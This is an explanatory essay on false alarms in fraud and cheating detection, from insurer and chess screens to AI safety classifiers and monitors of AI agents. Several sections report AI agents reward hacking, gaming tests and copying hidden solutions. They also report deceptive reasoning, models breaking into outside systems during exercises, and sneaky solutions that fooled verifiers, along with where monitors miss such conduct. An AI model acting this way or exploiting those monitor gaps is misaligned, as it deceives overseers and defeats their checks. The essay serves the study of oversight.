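An invented group of 1,000 honest eye doctors contains 900 generalists and 100 retina specialists. The generalists give an average of 2 eye injections per 100 visits, with a standard deviation of 2. The specialists give an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 8. If an insurer puts them all in one peer group, the average is 5.8 and the standard deviation is 11.8, most of which comes from the difference between the two kinds of practice. The average retina specialist then has a z-score of 2.9. With a threshold of 2.5, the insurer would flag about 72 of the 100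 specialists and almost none of the generalists.

The combined group also hides fraud. A generalist who bills for 20 injections per 100 visits, most of them fictitious, has a z-score of only 1.2 in the combined group but would have a score of 9 among generalists. Unlike any change to the threshold, separating the two kinds of practice would both remove nearly all the false alarms and catch this generalist.

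A screen can also flag honest doctors because they see many patients. If it adds up total payments, it will flag surgeons who operate quickly or work long hours. Scoring the rate per patient fixes that, but in a large practice even a small error in the baseline can look significant. Suppose doctors in a specialty charge for the most complex type of visit 30% of the time, but one doctor's patients are slightly sicker, so 33% would be right. Charging at that rate gives a z-score of 1.3 over 400 visits and 6.5 over 10,000, although the billing is correct in both cases. An underrated chess player likewise looks more suspicious as a monitor collects more games.

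The doctor's patients may be sicker because the doctor is good. Colleagues tend to refer their hardest cases to the person they trust most, and those cases need longer visits and rarer procedures. If a fraud screen flags the resulting bills, the doctor's competence has led to a false alarm. A doctor who works near a nursing home could have the same billing pattern without any special skill, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish a gifted specialist from one with an unusual location.

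Narrower peer groups help only until they become too small to give a reliable average. If only four surgeons in a region perform an operation and two of them overbill, the average makes overbilling look normal. An insurer can instead adjust the expected bill for each patient's diagnosis and age, much as Regan's chess model adjusts for each position. But doctors supply the diagnoses, so a dishonest doctor can record patients as sicker than they are.

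### Experts who ask an attacker's questions

Developers of AI models use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests that might help someone attack computers or make a biological weapon. Some professionals need to make almost the same requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic also describes breaking into systems and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as part of security professionals' daily work. The request itself may not show who is doing the work or who authorized it, the two facts that Anthropic says separate legitimate cases from harmful ones.

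When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts every intervention, justified or not, so it is neither of the two error rates. It is also a poor guide to how often the filter interrupts experts. The security-testing firm CovertSwarm complained in *Claude Fable 5*, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." If security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions, the filter could interrupt every one of those sessions and still stay well below 5% overall.

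GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gives a better idea of how the filter affected experts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on the test from 93.18% to 55.56%. This drop implies that the filter interfered with at least 37.6% of the questions. Exam questions differ from real research requests, but these were harmless and set off the filter far more often than an average session did.

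Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its security classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

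The company has since reduced the interruptions. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session from the new security safeguards than from the previous ones. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old one often could not do. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the safeguards got better at telling honest people from attackers.

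The August update mostly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It defined a false positive as a block on content outside the categories it meant to restrict. Under that definition, blocking an honest virologist's question about virology doesn't count as a false positive. As the filter wrongly blocks fewer beginners' questions, experts will make up a larger share of the honest people it stops.

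These false alarms therefore do affect experts, but usually because of their subject rather than their skill. A mediocre virologist and a brilliant one would both have their questions blocked. One exception was Fable 5's restriction on finding vulnerabilities, where the difficulty of the work was itself a reason to block it. Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of very complex flaws that typically only top security experts can identify, and was much less worried about flaws that other models could find.

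Anthropic justified the broad biology filter by citing the possibility of catastrophic misuse. It also said in August that waiting for a better filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of newer models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

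### Vetted access for professionals

If an expert and an attacker would type the same request, no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone, but developers can collect evidence about the person. This changes the base rate in the cost rule. If 1 in 1,000 unverified people who ask for an exploit is an attacker, compared with 1 in 100,000 verified people, then blocking a verified person should require evidence about 100 times as strong.

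Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, and individuals can apply with a government identity document. The next covers exploit development and authorized attempts to break into systems, and is open only to organizations. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work. The highest level is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications in two days and second-level applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the second-level reviews. Approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked.

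Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a similar program for biology. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them, and in April 2026 it was expanding its cyber defense program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and offers selected institutions less restricted access.

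These programs check identity and affiliation, which are useful evidence of honesty but poor measures of ability. A talented exploit developer who works alone can't apply for the level that covers exploit development. Vetting reduces false alarms about experts who have an employer and certificates. The remaining false alarms affect experts who lack one or the other.

### Errors that nobody records

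A wrongly declined card payment may leave no sign that anything went wrong. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), from the advisory firm Datos Insights, notes that many customers simply use another card without calling the bank. The bank is left with a declined payment and no complaint, just as it would be if a thief had given up. Datos Insights puts the worldwide cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025, but any such figure has to include a guess about the customers who never called. In a press release carried by The Green Sheet, a consultant at the payments company BPC said that very few banks measure what these errors cost them.

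Missing information can also distort the next version of the screen. If a bank labels every declined payment as fraud, its new model will learn the old model's mistakes. Wedge and colleagues avoided that problem by using fraud reports to label their data, but they could not match about 11,000 of the 122,913 relevant reports to a payment. Any of those payments that remained in their data would count as honest, so a model that correctly flagged one would appear to have raised a false alarm.

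Counting the wrong flags requires a review, because appeals cover only the people who file them. Suppose a screen flags 10,000 people, 1,000 of them appeal and 920 win. The share of flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.2%, if everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, to 99.2%, if they were all innocent. Open Minds reports that Michigan's fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, but the state had also failed to give many of the accused proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. Those who did appeal faced a long wait. The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to another report by FOX 17 (2016).

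Unfinished investigations leave the same uncertainty, because neither error rate is known until somebody resolves the cases. A later audit found that the Michigan agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Some of those claims were probably fraudulent, and others probably came from honest people still waiting for money.

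A random sample of flags gives a much better estimate. If reviewers examine 400 random flags and find 368 wrong, then about 92% of all flags are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points. A bank can also let a small random sample of flagged payments through and see which ones customers report as fraud. This costs some money, but it reveals wrong flags that customers never complain about.

An AI developer can't safely do the same with requests that might help someone build a weapon, and a reviewer who reads a blocked request may not be able to tell who sent it. The developer can partly solve this by measuring the share of verified professionals' permitted work that the filter still blocks. Nearly all of these professionals are presumably honest, so that share directly estimates the filter's false-alarm rate for experts.

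## Testing AI monitors on honest work

Developers of AI agents can measure false alarms more directly than banks can, because they can set an agent a task and inspect everything it did. Many now use a second AI model as the monitor. It receives the task, instructions about what counts as misconduct, and either the agent's answer or the full record of its actions (a transcript). It returns a yes or no, a score, or a list of suspicious passages.

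An AI monitor's standard for normal work comes from its training and instructions, not from an explicit baseline of honest performance like the one in Regan's chess model. Developers therefore can't calculate its false-alarm rate in advance and have to measure it by running the monitor on honest work and counting the flags.

### How to build a false-alarm test

The test starts with a set of runs that people have confirmed by hand to be honest. A developer who instead assumes that every flagged run was misconduct and every unflagged run was honest will find no false alarms and no missed misconduct.

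The test also needs runs with misconduct on the same tasks, or on tasks of similar difficulty. If all the cheating happened on hard tasks and all the honest work on easy ones, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every long, complicated program. In real use, that monitor would flag honest solutions to hard problems.

Anthropic published a review in September 2026 after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic checked three of the incidents and found that its existing cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. But the classifiers reacted to the instructions, which described an attack exercise, before the model had done anything, so they would presumably have blocked an honest run too. When Anthropic scored only the models'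 actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during such exercises because they flag so much.

Developers should test a monitor with the same types of input it will receive in use. Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the exercise as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning could also increase false alarms, since honest agents use it to explain unusual choices. A developer who removes it would have to measure the rates of false alarms and missed misbehavior again.

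The developer should report both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and estimate each from a large sample. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a monitor with that rate has about a 5% chance of raising none.

To test whether exceptional competence causes false alarms, the developer can also have the monitor attempt each task itself. The developer can then report false alarms separately for the tasks the monitor could and couldn't solve. If the monitor flagged 3 of 300 honest solutions in the first group and 12 of 300 in the second, the rates would be 1% and 4%, a difference that the overall rate of 2.5% would hide.

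### A benchmark of matched pairs

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one case of misconduct and one benign response to the same task. The pairs cover three kinds of misconduct. Safety violations include harmful advice and insecure code. For sycophancy, the researchers added a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that an expert favored a wrong answer, and kept only cases where a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, they added a temptation to the task, such as a statement that the system would accept the agent's own report on whether its tests had passed. Two reviewers had to agree that a response had gamed the task.

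The table gives detailed results for four of the 22 models tested as monitors. For these results, the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | False alarms: safety | False alarms: sycophancy | False alarms: gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 29% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 47% | 21% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 40% | 18% | 55% |
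| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 52% | 14% | 47% |

These false-alarm rates are very high, especially for gaming, where the monitors flagged about half of the benign responses. This may be because the temptation was part of the task, so a monitor that reacted to it would also flag an agent that resisted it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 85% of the misconduct and flagged 36% of the benign responses, so it was about 2.4 times as likely to flag misconduct as a benign response. Half the responses in the benchmark are misconduct, so about 70% of its flags were correct. If only 1 response in 100 were misconduct, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

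The monitors also differed in what they missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of safety violations and 24% of sycophancy cases, while GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of safety violations and 29% of sycophancy cases. Across all 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Part of this trade-off reflects how readily each model flags a case. If every monitor flagged at random, each at its own rate, the correlation would be −1. Some monitors did better than others on both measures, and Yang and colleagues single out GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast as comparatively balanced.

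Asking the monitors to quote evidence for their flags often made the flags less reliable. Gemini's misses fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarms rose from 36% to 58%, which lowered the likelihood ratio to 1.6. The ratio also fell for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, though Qwen3-14B had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Having to look for evidence may lead a model to read too much into innocent passages.

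Training a monitor on known misconduct did not solve the problem either. One small model learned to catch all the insecure code in its test while falsely flagging only 3% of the benign code, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A version trained on sycophancy missed little misconduct of any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses. Error rates for one kind of misconduct therefore poorly predict error rates for another.

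### Honest programs that fail hidden tests

Hidden tests provide a simpler monitor for code. *EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming competitions, with test files they could read or edit. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. An agent that copied the answers to the visible tests would probably fail some of the hidden ones.

Three commercial agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produced 14 programs that were flagged as reward hacks because they passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacks and three as heuristics, meaning partial solutions that exploited patterns in the tests. The other four were honest, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. So 29% of the flags were wrong, or 50% if heuristics count as honest. Each honest program failed only one hidden test, so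 allowing one failure would have cleared all four, though it might also have cleared some hacks.

Faulty tests are another source of error. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail.

AI judges that read the code did better than the hidden tests. On 290 submissions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one honest program, which had an adjustable parameter, and missed no known hacks. But the human reviewers looked mainly at submissions that some method had flagged, so they could have overlooked hacks that every method missed.

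The same judge did worse on more complex work. *EvilGenie* cites tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5 flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of reward hacks. METR had found 18 hacks in 789 runs. At those error rates, the judge would catch 15 of them and raise about 35 false alarms, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

### An audit of 453 fast GPU programs

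*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to look for reward hacking in GPU programs written by AI models. The researchers had already tested the programs on altered inputs, which exposed shortcuts that worked only on the original test data. Each judge then independently read the 453 programs that passed the tests and ran faster than the reference code.

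| Verdict | Programs | Assessment by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 | 4 hacks and 2 legitimate programs |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 | Incorrect algebra that the tests had not caught |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 | Mostly differences in how programs handled unusual inputs |
| Neither flagged it | 405 | Treated as legitimate |

If the four confirmed hacks were the only ones, 36 of GPT-5.5's 40 flags and 10 of Claude's 14 were false alarms about hacking. Many of those flags still pointed to real errors, which would matter to someone checking whether the code was correct. Zhang and colleagues report a manual review only for the six programs that both judges flagged, so neither judge's miss rate is known.

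One of the confirmed hacks calculated a running product and, once the result reached zero, stopped and left the remaining answers at zero. Zhang and colleagues count it as a hack because it exploited the fact that the test inputs would reach zero early. The answers are still right for ordinary numbers, since any number times zero is zero, and would be wrong only if an infinite or invalid value came later. The two legitimate programs had a fixed data size written into their code, which is standard practice in GPU programming because a compiler can produce faster code when it knows how many times a loop will run. The benchmark specified those sizes, but the judges had been instructed to check whether each program would work beyond the shapes in the test. They raised false alarms because their instructions defined misconduct more strictly than the benchmark's own rules did.

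Speed would not have separated the hacks from the legitimate programs. The four hacks ran 8.3, 4.3, 1.1 and 1.0 times as fast as the reference, and the two legitimate programs ran 2.2 and 1.7 times as fast.

The audit left out some of the most relevant honest work. Three problems in the original benchmark always have an answer of zero. GPT-5.5 identified this and returned zero without doing the calculation, which made its code up to 235 times faster. Zhang and colleagues excluded these problems because such speedups show skill at analyzing the problem rather than writing GPU code. That makes sense for a speed comparison, but the programs would have been excellent cases for a false-alarm test because they are correct for every input yet skip the reference program's operations, one of the things the judges had to look for.

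### Work the monitor could not have done

Some of the monitors in these studies probably could not have done some of the honest work they judged. The benign responses in *AutoMonitor-Bench* include correct answers to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students, and one of the monitors was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. But none of the three studies reports false alarms separately for work that the monitor could not have done, so they do not test whether monitors mistake exceptional honest competence for misconduct.

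*EvilGenie* hints that the problem may be small for some monitors. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5, honestly solved 77% of the problems with sound tests. Much older models also judged its submissions and those of Anthropic's agent. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4o raised no false alarms and GPT-3.5-turbo raised one, although GPT-3.5-turbo very probably could not have solved most of those problems. The judges' instructions listed specific signs of cheating, such as reading the test file, and recognizing those signs takes less skill than solving the problem. However, these were short programs, and the same approach may not work as well on a large project.

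The GPU audit also suggests that the judges' skill was not the main cause of the false alarms. GPT-5.5 had written both of the legitimate programs the judges flagged, so it flagged techniques it could use itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose own programs were slower on average, flagged far fewer programs than GPT-5.5 did. A difference in how strictly the two judges applied their instructions would explain this better than a difference in skill.

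### Error rates on everyday work

False alarms can also be measured on an agent's everyday work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI monitor allows or blocks potentially risky actions, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might sway it toward a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the monitor's two stages.

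| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Adding the second stage raises the likelihood ratio of a flag from about 11 to about 210, but also makes the monitor miss more dangerous actions. Because the estimate rests on only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

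The harmless actions came from employees' ordinary work, while the dangerous ones were selected cases, so the two sets were not matched. The error rates may be much worse when harmless and dangerous actions look alike. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode blocked 20% of the harmless actions and 19% of the dangerous ones, so a block was no evidence of danger. An AI model labeled the actions, with some human checking, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Both tests concern whether the user had authorized an action, so neither measures how the monitor reacts to unusual ability.

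### Precision figures in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Some give a monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. According to the American Enterprise Institute, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a precision of 81% for a monitor that looked for deception in models' reasoning and caught 84% of deceptive cases. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its earlier model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking.

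As in fraud screening, a monitor's precision depends on how often the model misbehaves, so it may not carry over to a more honest model. Suppose the monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's, and that its precision on o3 was 81%. It would then have flagged about 1% of o3's honest responses. If it flagged GPT-5-thinking's honest responses at the same rate, its precision on that model would be about 55%.

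*EvilGenie* notes that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 report how often its classifiers flagged reward hacking, but not how accurate those classifiers were. For Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier flagged 14% of runs on one set of tasks, while 5% failed hidden tests. Such figures are hard to interpret without a definition of reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*'s own tests, GPT-5 classified 4.5% of the same model's runs as reward hacks, or 25.3% with heuristics included.

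### Using unusual behavior to guide reviewers

A monitor can also look for rare behavior without deciding whether it is misconduct. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that compares groups of agents, such as several models working on the same benchmark. An AI model summarizes each action in general terms, so that two agents searching for a function in different projects get similar summaries. The software then places similar actions close together on a map and calculates

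difference at a point = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

The map highlights actions where this difference is large. A person opens a few of them and decides whether they are a problem.

The tool found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed an unusual cluster of actions in which the agent searched the project's version history, where it could have copied the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

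Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, had missed similar cheating on another benchmark. It labeled a search of the version history "a routine investigation step" until Zhong and colleagues gave it a report describing the exploit. A tool that looks for differences between groups can therefore expose cheating that a judge doesn't yet recognize.

In tests on three benchmarks, reviewers who followed the tool's suggested order would reach a confirmed case of misconduct after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. But the tool would also highlight an honest technique that only one model was skilled enough to use. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that unusual behavior is not necessarily misconduct, and they report no precision or miss rate because the tool gives no verdicts. Their tests also don't measure how much time reviewers would spend on honest novelties when there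 is no misconduct to find.

The method can miss cheating. If every group cheats in the same way, there is little difference between them to highlight, and a single dishonest run may be too small to form a visible cluster.

Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of cheating found with the tool to the instructions of several AI judges. They compared detection rates while holding false alarms at 5%, so a judge could not appear to improve just by flagging more. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led the stronger judge to focus too narrowly on those hacks.

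### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's review of the cybersecurity incidents shows how rare serious misconduct can be in a large set of transcripts. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious.

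The first filter looked for signs of internet access, so a solution that mentioned a web address might trigger it, but unusual ability alone would not. This worked as a first step because an agent could not have attacked an outside company without internet access. Many kinds of reward hacking don't require internet access, so a developer looking for them would need a different filter.

Anthropic does not give a false-alarm rate for the second stage. If it had been 0.4%, the rate for auto mode, Claude would have wrongly flagged about 37,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts. For at least half of its flags to be correct, Claude could have wrongly flagged at most seven transcripts, fewer than one in a million.

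Misses are harder to count, because nobody knows how many incidents a search has overlooked. OpenAI has said it cannot yet confidently measure its monitors' miss rates on open-ended real-world use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic's search found all four incidents the company already knew about. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

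## Checking a flag before acting on it

Some ways of checking whether a monitor's flag is right take much more time or effort than others. Recalculating a chess player's score takes computer time, and the player need not know about it. Retaking an examination can require weeks of study from the student. With an AI agent, the developer can easily run the task again overnight, but having an expert read the agent's work takes much more effort.

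### A quick screen and a full test in chess

FIDE checks chess games in two stages, first with Regan's quick screen and then with his slower full test. The screen can score every player within an hour of the games finishing, but it compares their moves only with broad averages for their ratings. The full test accounts for the exact positions they faced.

Regan reports that screening scores above 65 (three standard deviations above the average) often fall to the normal range on the full test. An invented example shows why. Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the program on 143 of 240 moves. The average for that rating is about 50%, or 120 matches, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so the screening score is about 65. Suppose also that 100 of the positions had an obvious best move that such a player would find 90% of the time, and that the other 140 were hard positions where the player would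 match the program 35% of the time. The expected number of matches is then 90 + 49 = 139, and the z-score is only 0.6. The performance looks like a 1 in 740 event on the screening test, but an honest player would do at least that well in these positions more than a quarter of the time.

Only the full test should support a judgment, because the screening score depends on the positions as well as the player's choices. Honest players with very high screening scores will disproportionately be those who had easy positions. Regan reports the two results on different scales, partly to remind arbiters that the screen is not a verdict. He has also resisted technology that would make full-test results available on demand during a tournament, because he wants to slow down the "rush to judgment".

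The screen is still useful for answering complaints. An accuser using a chess program may count a match whenever the program ranks the player's move first, even if it ranks another move higher a moment later. The accuser may also pick out a run of matching moves after seeing the game. Regan's software instead uses a fixed amount of analysis and normally counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60. If the score is below 60, officials might dismiss the complaint unless they have more specific evidence. If the score is above 60, they might investigate further, and evidence that doesn't come from a chess program could justify a full test.

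The full-test score should replace the screening score, because multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count the same moves twice. Requiring a player to fail both stages can't cause more false alarms than the full test alone, but it will miss a cheat whose screening score was ordinary. Both stages start from the player's rating, so the full test does not help an underrated player unless somebody corrects the rating first.

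### What a normal score leaves open

The same test can also make a cheater look honest. In September 2022 Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen in St. Louis, and Carlsen hinted that Niemann had cheated. The organizers asked Regan to analyze Niemann's recent games. According to Time, Regan found that Niemann had played more aggressively than the other players but within the expected range for his rating. Regan was not exonerating Niemann, however, because the test can miss a player who cheats only once or twice a game.

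A rough calculation shows why. By Regan's figures, a player rated 2700 matches a strong program on about 59% of moves. Over nine games, or 270 moves, the standard deviation is about 8 matches. If the player gets help once a game, and the help changes the move each time, that adds 9 matches and raises the average z-score by 1.1. Getting help three times a game adds 27 matches and raises it by 3.3. This fits Regan's rule of thumb that he could catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games.

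How much a normal score should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would have missed the cheating in question:

odds after a normal score = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a threshold of 2.50, the test would miss about 20% of players who got help three times a game, so a normal score cuts the odds of that kind of cheating to about a fifth of what they were. It would miss about 92% of players who got help once a game, so a normal score cuts the odds of that kind by only about 8%. A cheater can also lower the score by choosing the program's fourth- or fifth-ranked move. The grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he knew of a cheater whom Regan's test had missed, and Regan accepted that it was fair to lament the test's limited sensitivity.

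Other evidence about Niemann didn't settle what happened in St. Louis either. He admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, and Chess.com alleged that he had cheated in more than a hundred. Even before anyone looks at the moves, this raises the odds that he cheated, but it isn't evidence about a particular in-person game. The St. Louis officials tightened security after the accusation and found nothing, but those checks could not rule out help in an earlier game.

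### Checking the result itself

Some results can be checked without estimating how likely the performance was. If someone claims to have factored a large number, anyone can multiply the factors together and see whether they give that number.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme example. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, so any new one starts with very poor odds. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found this one with Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he released it only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000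 pages.

The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release. The table draws on the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities did |
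|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | The code proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis | Relied on the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Someone has changed a definition or added an assumption | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
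| Is the proof valid? | A bug in Lean lets a false proof through | Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, checked the exported proof |

The last precaution was sensible, because Lean's official checker has had such a bug before. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the developers fixed that bug within four hours of its discovery. One of the independent checkers went through the whole 61.6-gigabyte proof file in less than 28 minutes.

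The third question matters most for monitoring AI agents. An agent that quietly changed a definition to make a hard theorem easy would be reward hacking, and a monitor that only tested whether the code compiled would miss it. Direct verification is therefore only as good as the specification. Most software has no complete specification, so some of the GPU programs discussed earlier passed every test and still contained a hack.

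Even perfect verification of a result does not show how the agent got it. If an agent broke into a researcher's computer, found an unpublished proof and translated it into Lean, the proof would pass all four checks. In the cybersecurity exercises where Claude models entered real companies' systems, checking the final answer would not have revealed whose computers the models had used. To judge conduct, a developer needs records of what the agent opened, ran and connected to. A failed check is also not proof of misconduct, because a wrong result may come from an honest mistake.

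### Asking for an explanation

Sometimes the simplest check is to ask the person flagged. The grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 after officials confronted him with Regan's data. But a denial is little evidence of innocence, because most cheats also deny cheating. Time reports that Regan told another grandmaster he either had cheated or was an unprecedented exception to the model. The player denied cheating, and Regan passed his findings to the website that had asked for them.

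An explanation of how the work was done is more useful than a denial, provided the reviewer can follow it. AI systems may perform somewhat worse if they have to make their work easy to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to read. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the original model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

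Kirchner and colleagues then took a different approach, training a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They told a much larger model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier were added to its next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working.

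By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than it had been at the start. But it had gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to read, and with a very small one the training became unstable. The sneaky solutions are a warning for anyone who relies on explanations, because people got worse at spotting their errors as training went on. (That finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.)

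A later experiment suggests that the legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and then a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check.

| System | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
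| Solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% may exaggerate the older method's loss. Kim and Lee point out that their version of that method did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of the loss. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

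Separating the solver from the translator has a drawback for a monitor looking for misconduct. The translator writes after the solver has finished, so its explanation is an argument for the answer and not a record of how the solver found it. Even if the solver had copied the answer from a hidden file, the translator might still produce a good argument for it.

A good way to test an explanation is to ask what else would be true if it were right. The GPU code that ran 1,101 times faster than its reference program supposedly did so by skipping the scoring for texts of up to 2,048 tokens. If so, the speedup should be much smaller on longer texts. A reviewer can time it on short and long texts without understanding the rest of the code, and the measurements don't depend on how persuasively the explanation is written.

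### The Garfield High School retest

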